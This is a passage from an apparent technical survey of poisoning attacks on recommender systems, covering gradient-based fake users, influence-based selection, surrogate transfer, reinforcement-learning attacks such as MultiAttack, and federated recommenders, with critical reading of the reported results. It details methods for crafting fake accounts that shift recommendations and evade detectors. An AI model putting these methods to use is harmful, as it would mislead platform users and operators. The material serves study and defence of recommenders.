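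Fake accounts that pass one detection test can still be caught by another. Fang and colleagues promoted items with both the plain and the disguised version of the attack, then trained a separate detector against each, using 800 of its fake users and 800 genuine ones. On data from the review site Yelp, with fake users equal to 1% of genuine users, each version put a promoted item on the top-10 lists of about 41% of users. After the detector removed suspected accounts, the figure fell to 11% for the plain version and 16% for the disguised one. In this test, disguise barely weakened the attack and helped it withstand detection, but the detector still removed most of its effect. A real operator would rarely have hundreds of confirmed examples of the attack under way, so these detection results are probably optimistic.

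### Exact gradients

The formula that Li and colleagues use for the gradient is an approximation. Tang and colleagues split the exact gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_{\tilde{M}} R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde{M}} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \tilde{M}}$$

The first part covers any direct effect of the fake data on the prediction formula, and the second covers the indirect effect through the parameters the model learns. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier attacks ignored the second part. The 2016 attack gets a direct effect by writing each item's embedding as a formula that contains the ratings, but it holds all user embeddings constant. This causes no error in the one-dimensional example, where the user embeddings are fixed at 1 by assumption. In a real model, a change in a film's embedding also changes the embeddings of the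 people who watched it, which then changes the embeddings of the other films they watched.

To capture all of this, Tang and colleagues store the model's parameters at every training step and work backwards through the steps, a technique known as unrolling. The memory and extra time it needs grow in proportion to the number of steps, which makes it impractical for a large model. Unrolling only the last few steps needs less of both. They compared the two on artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using an attack meant to promote one item. The item reached the top-10 lists of 56.8% of genuine users when they unrolled all 100 steps, and 36.8% when they unrolled only the last five, which took a twentieth of the memory and extra time.

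With a different model, unrolling every step gave a more exact gradient but a weaker attack than unrolling only some of them. Tang and colleagues suspect that small errors in the gradient let the search escape poor solutions, such as the +2 rating in the example above.

The same experiment also shows why results from promotion attacks are poor evidence about overall quality. Fake users made up a tenth of all accounts and pushed one item onto more than half of all lists, yet the recommender's accuracy on the genuine users' hidden items hardly changed. The method optimises whatever score the attacker chooses, and here the score depended only on the promoted item.

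### Choosing fake users by their influence

Projected gradient ascent and unrolling both need the model to be trained again and again. Retraining a large online recommender once can take from a few hours to days, according to *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), which replaces it with an influence function. This tool from statistics estimates how a trained model would change if one record were added or removed, or given a different weight. For an added record $z$, the change in a prediction $f$ is roughly

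$$\Delta f \approx -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

where $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the new record, which shows how hard the record pulls on the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. It shows how firmly the existing data hold the parameters in place. The attacker trains the model once, computes both, and can then score any number of candidate records.

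In the one-dimensional example, a fake rating of −2 on the item with four ratings pulls with a force of 5.6, and the Hessian is 10, so the estimated fall in $v$ is 0.56. The actual fall is 0.47, so the estimate is 20% too high. For the item with 100 ratings, the estimate is within about 1% of the true value. The approximation is least accurate for items with few ratings, where a fake rating has the most effect.

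The combined effect of several records also differs from the sum of their separate estimates. For two fake ratings of −2 on the first item, the estimates sum to a fall of 1.12 in $v$, but the true fall is 0.80. The second rating has less effect because the first has already moved the item and added data that make it harder to move further. An attacker who ranks fake users by their individual scores may therefore pick several whose effects largely overlap.

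*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) introduced Infmix, an attack that uses such estimates to choose whole fake users. One component, Usermix, needs only a few known users to generate many candidate profiles that look like those of real users. A second component estimates how much each candidate would harm the recommender, without retraining it, and the attack uses the candidates with the highest estimates. Wu and colleagues report that Infmix outperformed other attacks on six recommenders and four datasets. Wang, Gao and colleagues classify it among attacks that degrade the system as a whole.

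Selecting complete profiles avoids a conversion step that adjusting ratings one by one requires. Gradient methods produce fractional values, which the attacker must convert into clicks or whole stars. Tang and colleagues, for example, turn every value of at least 0.2 into a click and discard the rest. Some of the computed effect may be lost in this conversion. A candidate profile is realistic from the start, so its harm is estimated for the exact profile the attacker will enter. However, the attack can only be as strong as the best candidates the generator produces.

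Fang and colleagues instead use influence to select genuine users. They pick the 400 whose ratings most affect the predictions for the item they want to promote, and compute fake ratings to suit those users alone. They also tried 400 randomly chosen users, and the comparison gives some idea of how much the influence estimates help. The table shows the share of users in a dataset of Amazon music ratings whose top-10 list contained the promoted item.

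| Users for whom the attacker optimises | 0.5% fake users | 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|
| 400 chosen at random | 9.4% | 56.5% |
| All 8,844 | 13.6% | 58.3% |
| 400 chosen by influence | 15.2% | 60.2% |

Choosing by influence increased the effect by more than half compared with choosing at random when there were few fake users, but the selection method hardly mattered when there were ten times as many. Careful selection seems most useful to an attacker who can create only a few accounts.

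*IndirectAD* provides more recent evidence that well-designed fake data can work even in small amounts. Its fake users interact with a trigger item that connects people's current tastes with the less relevant item the attacker wants to promote. When fake data made up 0.1% of a set of Amazon book interactions, the promoted item appeared on 1.14% of top-20 lists, while the closest comparable attack had no effect. With 0.05% fake data, the item still appeared on 0.38% of lists. Untargeted attacks are unlikely to work with so little fake data. An attacker promoting one item can use every fake user to promote it, but an attacker who wants to worsen everyone's recommendations has to spread the same number of fake users over thousands of items, including popular ones that a few ratings barely affect.

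### Attacking a model through a stand-in

All these calculations need the victim's training loss and parameters. An attacker who lacks them can compute the fake users on a surrogate model and hope the victim responds the same way.

Tang and colleagues tested how far that hope is justified on Gowalla, the dataset of places people visited. They used about 13,100 genuine users and 131 fake ones. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorization that gives recorded clicks more weight than blanks. The attack promoted five popular places, and the table shows the share of users with at least one of them in their top 50 recommendations.

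| Victim model | Before | After | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, the same model as the surrogate | 10.1% | 14.1% | 39% |
| NCF, which combines embeddings with a neural network | 11.8% | 12.5% | 7% |
| CML, which scores items by distance instead of dot product | 11.6% | 16.0% | 38% |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network that reconstructs a user's history | 9.6% | 16.8% | 76% |
| ItemCF, an item-based nearest-neighbour model | 15.0% | 25.5% | 70% |

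The attack barely worked against NCF but harmed two other victims more than the surrogate for which the attacker had computed it. The outcome evidently depends on both the victim's sensitivity and its similarity to the surrogate. A test on one surrogate can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger to a particular system. Fake users computed with the older shortcut, which ignores the second part of the gradient, usually transferred much less well.

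For places in the less popular half, the share of WRMF users who saw one rose from 0.05% to 1.8%. This was a more than thirtyfold increase, but popular places gained more percentage points. Items with few interactions are easy to move, as in the one-dimensional example, but they start far from the top of the list.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, argue that attacks weaken against victims that differ from the surrogate because the fake data fit the surrogate too closely. The search exploits details of the surrogate's structure that other victims lack, much as a model can memorise details of its training data. A more sophisticated surrogate is not necessarily better. When they used LightGCN as the surrogate instead of WRMF, the attack of Tang and colleagues became stronger against LightGCN itself but weaker against WRMF and BPR.

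### Preparing for the worst nearby model

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, SharpAP, computes fake data that still work when the surrogate changes a little. It adds a third level to the problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{M}} \; \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^* + \Delta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, M, \tilde{M})$$

In each round, SharpAP first trains the surrogate on the genuine and fake data. It then shifts the surrogate's parameters by a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that most increases the attack loss $L_{\text{atk}}$, which is low when the attack succeeds. The shifted model approximates the worst case for the attack among nearby models. Finally, SharpAP adjusts the fake data to work better against this shifted model. The shift requires only one extra gradient computation per round, so it adds little running time.

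The reasoning behind the method is a bound. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the attack loss is smooth with constant $c$, then

$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v) \le L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\epsilon^2$$

An ordinary attack reduces only the first term on the right. SharpAP also reduces the second, which is large when the attack's success is sensitive to small changes in the surrogate's parameters. Suppose one set of fake users has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate with a gradient of size 10, and another has a loss of 1.2 with a gradient of size 2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first two terms add up to 1.5 for the first set and 1.3 for the second, so SharpAP would choose the second set, while an ordinary attack would choose the first because its loss on the surrogate is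 lower.

The weak point is the assumption that the victim's parameters are close to the surrogate's. Xie and colleagues defend it by arguing that different recommenders learn embeddings from the same data. But two models can make identical predictions with parameters that are far apart. For example, reversing the sign of every number in every user and item embedding leaves all the dot products unchanged. An attack would work equally well on both models, and one could restate the bound for models that are close after such a reversal. The restated bound still would not cover a graph model, which mixes embeddings before it computes scores, or a victim with longer embeddings than the surrogate. The bound gives a reason why the method might help, but no guarantee for a victim whose parameters the attacker has never seen.

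The case for SharpAP therefore rests on experiments, all of which measured promotion. The attacker added 1% fake users and tried to get any of five randomly chosen items onto top-20 lists. SGL and SimGCL are graph models with an additional training task. The results below are for MovieLens-1M, with WRMF as the surrogate.

| Victim model | No attack | Attack of Tang and colleagues | The same attack with SharpAP |
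|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, the same model as the surrogate | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The original attack gained 1.3 percentage points on WRMF, the surrogate's own model, and less than one point on each of the others. SharpAP made little difference on WRMF, where the attack did not have to transfer to a different model, but on BPR and LightGCN it raised the share of lists by about 30% over the original attack. Xie and colleagues report a 48% gain for BPR, but they compare SharpAP with no attack. Adding SharpAP to four other attacks also improved them on every victim, as it did on Gowalla and on Amazon book data.

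Xie and colleagues tested SharpAP against three defences on LightGCN. One removes suspected fake users, and the other two make training more resistant to attack. All three weakened SharpAP, but even against the most effective defence it worked better than the original attack did with none.

The exact sizes of the gains may not be reliable. The unattacked score for SimGCL on MovieLens-1M is 1.5% in one table and 2.4% in another. SharpAP's scores against WRMF and BPR are also identical to four decimal places whichever of the two surrogates the attacker uses, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The general pattern appears across many combinations of attack, victim and dataset and doesn't depend on these entries.

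None of these experiments measured whether recommendations became worse overall. The method would allow an untargeted goal, since an attacker could replace the promotion loss with one that rewards damage, but the damage might not carry over to other victims as well as promotion does. Promotion succeeds if the fake users pull a few items towards many people, and most recommenders that learn embeddings respond to that pull in a similar way. An untargeted attack has to disturb the order of many items at once, and that order may depend more on the particular model. Attackers who can observe the victim's recommendations can reduce this uncertainty by trying out fake users and learning from how the real system responds.

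## Learning to attack through queries, with one agent or several

Reinforcement learning lets an attacker improve fake users automatically by trial and error. It needs many responses from a recommender and a score for how well each attempt worked, but not the victim model's gradients or training data. An attacker who wants to promote one item can use the number of recommendation lists that contain it as the score. An untargeted attack is harder to score because the loss of recommendation quality depends on what genuine users would have liked, which the attacker cannot see.

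### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement-learning program, or agent, makes a series of choices and receives a reward, a number that measures how well they turned out. Here, the agent builds a fake profile one item at a time. The state is the list of items already in the profile, and the action is the choice of the next one. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

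Suppose an agent can fill its profiles from item group A or item group B, and starts by choosing each equally often. Profiles from A earn a reward of 0.02 and profiles from B earn 0.06, so the expected reward is 0.04. The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward, which is -0.02 for A and 0.02 for B. B's advantage is positive, so training makes B more likely. In practice the expected reward depends on the state, and many attacks train a second model, the critic, to predict it. The policy is then called the actor.

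A single high reward may be luck. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, therefore limits how far the policy can move in one round. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\psi,\, 1+\psi)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function cuts $\rho$ back to the nearest limit when it leaves the range. With $\psi = 0.2$, the agent gains nothing by raising the probability of B from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one round.

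The reward for a fake profile usually arrives only once the profile is complete and in the system. A discount factor determines how much of that reward counts towards earlier choices. With a factor of 0.99, the first of 30 choices gets credit for about 75% of a reward that arrives with the last choice.

### Attacks with a single agent

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent that injects fake behaviour into a black-box recommender and improves its strategy from the rewards. Song and colleagues tested it on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets. The main obstacle is the number of items. An agent that chooses directly among 17,632 items will try most of them rarely or never, so it learns little about them. Song and colleagues therefore arranged the items in a binary tree, where the agent can reach any of the 17,632 through at most 15 two-way choices.

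Attackers can observe the effect of their fake users through spy users, accounts in the victim system whose recommendations they can read. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses 50 of them. Its attack, CopyAttack, copies real users' profiles from one platform to another, for example from Netflix to MovieLens, because real profiles look genuine. It injects up to 30 profiles and checks the spy users' lists after every third one. The reward is the share of spy users whose list contains the promoted item.

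The Netflix data contained 478,471 users whose profiles the agent could copy. Fan and colleagues grouped similar users in a tree with a small policy at each fork. Six levels with nine branches per fork are enough to hold all the users, so the agent makes six choices among nine options instead of one choice among nearly half a million. The attack also excludes profiles that lack the promoted item and trims the rest. A version without the tree had produced no result after 48 hours, while the other versions took a few hours.

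CopyAttack raised the promoted items' hit rate in top-20 lists from 4.6% to 27.0% on MovieLens-20M, while copying randomly chosen profiles had almost no effect. The gain may be less impressive than it looks. To save time, Fan and colleagues ranked each test item against 100 randomly chosen items instead of the whole catalogue. If they scored the promoted items the same way, an item ranked at random would appear in about 20% of lists.

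In *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022) introduced KGAttack, which uses public facts about items, such as a film's director and actors, to narrow the choice of items to add to a profile. At each step, it selects an item already in the profile and then picks the next one from items with related attributes. They compared it with PoisonRec and with a simple method that combines the promoted item with random ones. The table shows the promoted item's hit rate in top-20 lists.

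| Dataset | No attack | Promoted item plus random items | PoisonRec | KGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0% | 46.4% | 61.0% | 67.2% |
| Book-Crossing | 19.1% | 70.6% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Last.FM | 19.3% | 24.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |

On the first two datasets, the simple recipe achieved most of the effect without any learning. An untargeted attacker has no such recipe because there is no single item to put in every profile.

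The victim in these tests was PinSage, a graph model that can compute embeddings for new users without retraining, so the attacker saw the effect of each fake profile immediately. A recommender that must retrain first would delay every reward, so *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* trains its agent on a simulated recommender. Cheng and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently and can be unstable to train. Both are serious drawbacks when every piece of feedback requires more fake accounts on a live service.

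### Fake friends as well as fake clicks

Some recommenders also learn from a social network, on the assumption that friends have similar tastes. A fake user can then do harm through social links as well as clicks. *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) describes a crude attack tested on data from Epinions, a product review site. It used 150 fake accounts, about 5% of the network. Each account gave every item one star and exchanged trust links with the same well-connected user. The attack raised the average error of one item-based method by about 22%, from 1.02 to 1.24 stars.

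*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to choose the clicks and the links together. The paper describes its attack, MultiAttack, as the first untargeted black-box attack on social recommenders. The attacker knows neither the model nor which users clicked which items, but can see the whole social network and how popular each item is. Wang and colleagues argue that platforms such as Quora and Zhihu make the network and item popularity public.

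They first ran small experiments with ten fake users to find out which clicks and links do the most harm. They divided the items into nine groups by popularity and filled the fake profiles from one group at a time. Profiles of cold-start items, which have very few recorded interactions, lowered recommendation quality most, especially when filled with the least popular 10%. Profiles of very popular items sometimes improved it, plausibly because extra clicks on popular items match what many genuine users do.

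They compared random social links, links within one community of friends, and links between communities. Links between communities did the most damage on both datasets, but links within a community clearly improved recommendations on one of them.

A simplified example shows why links between communities can do harm. Suppose everyone in one community has the taste embedding (1, 0), everyone in another has (0, 1), and the model describes each user partly by the average of their friends. A fake user with equal numbers of friends in both communities gets the average (0.5, 0.5). If this account becomes the fifth friend of someone in the first community, the average of that person's friends shifts from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). For someone with 13 genuine friends, roughly the average in the LastFM data that Wang and colleagues used, it shifts only to about (0.96, 0.04). The fake user thus passes a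 little of each community's taste to the other. If the account linked only to people in the first community, its embedding would be (1, 0) and would reinforce the tastes the model had already learned.

### Three agents and a shared critic

Before creating fake users, MultiAttack divides the social network into communities. DeepWalk follows random paths from friend to friend and gives similar embeddings to users who often appear close together on these paths. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, determines the number of communities. K-means then clusters the embeddings into that many groups.

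Three agents build each fake user over 30 steps. At every step:

1. The first social agent picks a community and then a user within it.
2. The second social agent does the same but must pick a different community.
3. The item agent picks an item from the least popular 10% of the catalogue.
4. The attack links the fake user to both chosen users and adds the item to the profile.

Finally, the attack removes duplicate items. After every two fake users, it reads the lists of 50 spy users, computes a reward and uses it to train the agents.

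Each agent sees only its own part of the situation. The social agents see the network, and the item agent sees the items chosen so far. The critic sees all of this and predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. In simplified form, the advantage at step $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j r_{t+j} - V(o_t^1, o_t^2, o_t^3)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount factor, $o_t^1$, $o_t^2$ and $o_t^3$ are what the three agents observe, and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Each agent then updates its policy with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, with the same limit of 20% as in the earlier example.

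All the agents receive the same reward, which encourages them to cooperate but doesn't show how much each one contributed. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.10 and the actual reward is 0.14, all three agents become more likely to repeat their choices, even if one chose poorly and the other two made up for it. Over many attempts, the poor choice should lead to lower rewards on average, so the agents can eventually learn to avoid it.

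The agents may not get many attempts, however. With one reward for every two fake users, a budget of 38 fake users yields only 19 rewards. To learn more from each batch of experience, Wang and colleagues update the agents on it several times. Ten updates per batch worked best on their smallest dataset and 15 on the other two.

### Splitting one large choice into small ones

A single agent that chose an item and two users in one action would have to choose among $|V| \times |U|^2$ combinations, where $|V|$ is the number of items and $|U|$ is the number of users. With separate agents, the numbers of options add up instead of multiplying. The table gives these counts for the three datasets Wang and colleagues used. LastFM records which musicians people listened to, and Ciao and Epinions record interactions with products. The last row counts the items in the least popular tenth of the catalogue,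 plus all users once for each social agent.

| | LastFM | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,892 | 7,375 | 40,163 |
| Items | 17,632 | 104,975 | 139,738 |
| Social links | 25,434 | 111,781 | 487,183 |
| Fake users | 2%, about 38 | 2%, about 148 | 0.5%, about 201 |
| Options for one joint choice | 63 billion | 5.7 trillion | 225 trillion |
| Options for three separate choices | 5,500 | 25,000 | 94,000 |

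Choosing a community first reduces the options further. With LastFM's 1,892 users split into 20 communities of about 95 each, a social agent chooses among 20 communities and then among about 95 users, instead of among all 1,892 at once.

Most of the reduction in options comes from making the choices separately. On LastFM, three separate choices would involve only about 21,400 options, even if the item agent could pick any item in the catalogue. A single agent could get much the same reduction by choosing the item, the first user and the second user in sequence, just as PoisonRec's agent reaches an item through a series of small decisions. The number of combinations is therefore a good reason to avoid one joint choice, but a weak reason to use several agents.

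### A reward that stands in for lost quality

Because the attacker cannot calculate NDCG, MultiAttack rewards its agents for the share of cold-start items in the spy users' lists:

$$r = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{|L_s \cap C|}{k}$$

Here $S$ is the set of spy users, $L_s$ is the top-k list of spy user $s$, and $C$ is the set of cold-start items. With 50 spy users and top-10 lists, there are 500 places. If an attack increases the number filled by cold-start items from 50 to 75, the reward rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

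Wang and colleagues justify this choice by observing that, when the recommender was trained on genuine data, its lists contained fewer cold-start items as its accuracy improved. This happened on all three datasets, and after 800 rounds of training, cold-start items made up less than 30% of the lists. The same relationship between cold-start items and accuracy need not hold under attack.

If a user's only two relevant items are at ranks 1 and 4 of a top-10 list, an attack that puts irrelevant cold-start items at ranks 5 to 10 can raise the reward by 0.6 while NDCG@10 stays at 0.88. Replacing the two relevant items with popular films that the user dislikes reduces NDCG@10 to zero without changing the reward. Cold-start items can also be good recommendations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing more of them might make recommendations more diverse, though they argue that too many would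 cost a platform money. They also warn that unpopular items can include restricted ones, such as violent films that a system might recommend to children.

The measured damage is still valid despite the imperfect reward, because the final tests use NDCG, recall and precision. But an attack with a better reward might do more harm than MultiAttack. For example, an attacker could give the spy users real people's histories with some items held back, then check how often the recommender suggests those items. The current reward also has a weakness that helps defenders, because an operator can see every user's list and could easily monitor for a sudden increase in cold-start items.

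The attack budget excludes spy users, although they add to the resources the attack needs. On LastFM, MultiAttack used 50 spy users to guide about 38 fake users, equal to 2% of the number of genuine users. If the attacker also had to create the spy accounts, the total would be about 4.7%.

### Damage with fixed parameters

For the main test, Wang and colleagues built a social recommender from GraphSAGE, a graph model that can compute embeddings for new users without retraining. They kept its parameters fixed, so the fake users changed only the graph from which the model computed its embeddings, which makes this an evasion attack.

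MultiAttack reduced NDCG@10 from 0.1567 to 0.1184 on LastFM, from 0.1236 to 0.1061 on Ciao and from 0.1946 to 0.1542 on Epinions. The table compares these changes with those from the other attacks. The adapted version of PoisonRec uses one agent and the same reward as MultiAttack, but chooses from all items and users.

| Attack | LastFM | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items, random links | +1.2% | +0.9% | −0.6% |
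| Random cold-start items, random links | −3.1% | −0.4% | −12.8% |
| Random items, random links | −5.9% | −1.4% | −13.8% |
| Random items, links to users with many friends | −6.1% | −3.7% | −6.2% |
| PoisonRec, adapted to untargeted attacks | −5.0% | −1.2% | −14.6% |
| Random items, learned links between communities | −19.3% | −8.4% | −6.9% |
| MultiAttack with two agents | −24.3% | −13.8% | −21.0% |
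| MultiAttack with three agents | −24.4% | −14.2% | −20.8% |

The learned attack was clearly the strongest on all three datasets, but its lead over simple attacks varied. On LastFM, it did about four times as much damage as random fake users. On Epinions, random fake users did two thirds as much damage as the learned attack, so an operator with similar data should worry about crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

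The damage also took different forms. On LastFM, recall@20 fell by 23%, almost as much as NDCG@10, so many relevant items dropped out of the top 20. On Epinions, recall@20 fell by only 6% while NDCG@5 fell by 29%, so most relevant items stayed in the top 20 but moved down. This drop in rank matters most on a service that shows only a few recommendations at a time.

### Damage after retraining

Wang and colleagues also tested MultiAttack as a poisoning attack. The retrained victim models were SocialLGN, which adds social links to LightGCN, and SBPR, an older collaborative-filtering method that adds them to BPR. The table gives NDCG@10.

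| Victim | Dataset | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialLGN | LastFM | 0.2533 | 0.2435 | −3.9% |
| SocialLGN | Ciao | 0.0327 | 0.0297 | −9.2% |
| SBPR | LastFM | 0.1998 | 0.1935 | −3.2% |

When the victims were retrained, the losses on LastFM were only about a sixth of the 24% seen with fixed parameters. Retraining may protect a recommender because genuine interactions pull the embeddings back towards accurate values, but the experiments cannot confirm this, since the retrained victims were also different models. Before the attack, SocialLGN scored much higher than GraphSAGE on LastFM but only about a quarter as high as GraphSAGE on Ciao. Wang and colleagues may therefore have prepared or scored the data differently in the two tests, so only the relative losses are worth comparing.

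The result for SBPR may be partly chance. MultiAttack lowered NDCG@10 by 0.0063, but the attack that used random items and links to users with many friends raised it by the same amount, from 0.1998 to 0.2061, and the two other attacks also raised it slightly. These attacks may have helped SBPR, or its score may vary this much each time it is retrained. The tables include no repeated runs or error ranges to show which is true. The evidence is somewhat stronger for SocialLGN, because none of the other attacks lowered its NDCG@10 by more than 1.2% on either dataset.

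Retraining would also slow the attack on a live platform. If the agents needed a newly trained victim for each reward, the LastFM attack would need 19 rounds of retraining, the Ciao attack 74 and the Epinions attack about 100. If the platform retrained once a day, the attacker would need more than three months to get enough feedback for the Epinions attack, and the fake accounts would have to survive that long.

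### Which parts of MultiAttack matter

The preliminary experiments suggested that cold-start items do the most harm. In the main results, however, fake users with randomly chosen cold-start items did less damage on all three datasets than those with items chosen at random from the whole catalogue. The gaps are small, at most three percentage points of NDCG@10. Wang and colleagues support the use of cold-start items by comparing them with popular ones, which did the least damage on every dataset.

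Cold-start items seem more useful when combined with the rest of the method. MultiAttack became weaker when Wang and colleagues let the item agent choose from the whole catalogue. Limiting the agent to cold-start items may help mainly by giving it fewer items to explore. The limit also suits the reward, since clicks on cold-start items directly help such items get onto more lists.

The evidence that links between communities help an attack varies by dataset. With random items, learned links of this kind produced 79% of MultiAttack's damage on LastFM and 59% on Ciao, but on Epinions they did only half as much damage as random links. The preliminary experiment on social links covered only LastFM and Ciao, so it could not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues conclude that links and items need coordination, and on Epinions the full attack did three times as much damage as the version with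 learned links and random items. But the full attack also restricts the items to cold-start ones and lets an agent choose among them, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The experiments also do not show that three agents are better than two. In the two-agent version, one agent makes all the social choices in sequence, and the other chooses the items. Its NDCG@10 differed from that of the three-agent version by 0.0002 on LastFM and 0.0005 on both Ciao and Epinions, where two agents were slightly ahead. These differences may be due to chance. In a separate experiment on the number of updates, MultiAttack's best score on LastFM was 0.1194, compared with 0.1184 in the main results, a gap five times as large as the one between two and three agents on this dataset.

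The comparison with PoisonRec doesn't isolate the number of agents either. PoisonRec's single agent had to search all items and all users, while MultiAttack's agents had a shortlist of items and a division into communities to guide them. Another variant of MultiAttack, which removed the agents and picked cold-start items and users from different communities at random, was weaker than the full attack. This is evidence that learning helps. To test whether several agents help, researchers would have to give a single agent the same shortlists, reward and order of small choices.

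The attack became weaker when its social agents could link to anyone, regardless of community, and when the Louvain algorithm alone determined the communities, without DeepWalk and K-means.

### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues checked whether an operator could recognise the fake users on LastFM. Their detector grouped accounts by social links and behaviour and flagged those that did not fit well into any dense group.

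| Attack | Fake users detected | Fall in precision@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, random links | 4% | 6.3% |
| Random cold-start items, random links | 6% | 3.3% |
| PoisonRec, adapted | 22% | 6.9% |
| Random items, links to users with many friends | 24% | 6.6% |
| MultiAttack | 6% | 25.6% |

MultiAttack was almost as hard to detect as the random attacks and did about four times as much damage as the strongest other attack. With so few fake users, however, 6% is only two or three accounts. The results also omit how many genuine users the detector flagged by mistake, so an operator cannot tell whether the detector would be usable.

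A detector designed for MultiAttack would probably find more of its fake users. They choose items only from the least popular tenth of the catalogue and make friends in many different communities, and few genuine users are likely to do both. An attacker could disguise the fake users by adding some popular items to their choices, but popular items did little or no harm in the tests, so the disguised users would probably do less damage.

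MultiAttack also lowered recommendation quality on LastFM when the victim model used adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on deliberately disturbed data or parameters. The simpler attacks hardly affected this model. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may not have prepared it for MultiAttack's unusual combinations of items and social links.

Adding fake users didn't always make an attack stronger. On LastFM, the random attack and the adapted PoisonRec barely improved beyond about 25 fake users, while MultiAttack performed best at every budget tested. It clearly outperformed the others once profiles contained more than ten items. Wang and colleagues recommend no more than 30 items per profile, because longer profiles may be easier to detect.

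### Later attacks

No other group appears to have published a replication of MultiAttack, and most later work has gone back to attacks that promote items. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a coordinator that directs a group of fake users and can pause, slow down or replace them during an attack. The attack is designed to preserve the quality of other recommendations. The attacker in *AlignPoison* can submit any invented history to the recommender and read the resulting list, so it would not need permanent spy accounts.

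In *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent on a surrogate model. The agent took 1.5 million steps across 15 simulated recommenders, far more than anyone could take on a live service. It learned to pick real profiles from another platform and alter them slightly. With 3% fake users, the promoted items appeared in about 25% of top-10 lists on a recommender the agent had not trained on, compared with 2% for random profiles. Agate and colleagues expect attacks on overall recommendation quality to transfer less well from a surrogate.

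An attack on fairness provides some evidence about overall recommendation quality after retraining. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026) trained an agent to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. The agent chooses the items in each fake profile and whether to register the fake user as male or female. A surrogate model, retrained on the fake data at regular intervals, supplies the reward. Wang and Ge added 60 fake users to a Last.fm dataset with 587 genuine ones, and 180 to MovieLens-1M. The table shows how NDCG@50 changed after the victim models retrained.

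| Victim | Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | Last.fm | −10.5% | −19.2% |
| NCF | Last.fm | −3.9% | −12.2% |
| LightGCN | MovieLens-1M | −2.6% | −4.1% |
| NCF | MovieLens-1M | +6.9% | +5.2% |

The attack widened the gap in all four cases, but its effect on overall quality ranged from a substantial loss to a gain. The attack budget probably explains part of the difference, since fake users equalled about 10% of genuine users on Last.fm but only 3% on MovieLens-1M. On Last.fm, they supplied 18,000 interactions, compared with 160,427 genuine ones. The budget cannot explain why the same fake data harmed LightGCN and improved NCF on MovieLens-1M.

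Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary to reduce recommendation quality. Wang and Ge also adapted Tang and colleagues' gradient-based attack to the same goal. Against LightGCN on Last.fm, it lowered NDCG@50 by 11.0% for men and 14.4% for women. Compared with the learned attack, the drop was slightly larger for men and smaller for women.

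## Sending harmful updates to federated recommenders

Fake ratings, clicks and friends harm a recommender only indirectly, because the attacker has to work out or learn how training will turn them into embeddings. An attacker can harm a federated recommender more directly, because users' devices do part of the training and a malicious device can send the server any result.

### Training on users' devices

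In federated recommendation, each user's ratings and clicks stay on that user's phone or computer, which protects privacy. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, describe the usual training round:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current item embeddings and any other shared parameters.
2. Each device trains the model on its own user's data.
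3. The device keeps the user's embedding and sends back its changes to the shared parameters.
4. The server combines the changes into a new shared model.

The standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

$$G \leftarrow G - \eta \sum_{i \in S} p_i\, g_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{s \in S} |D_s|}$$

$G$ stands for the shared parameters, $S$ for the selected devices, $g_i$ for the gradient that device $i$ sends and $\eta$ for the step size. $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on device $i$, so devices with more data have more influence on the update.

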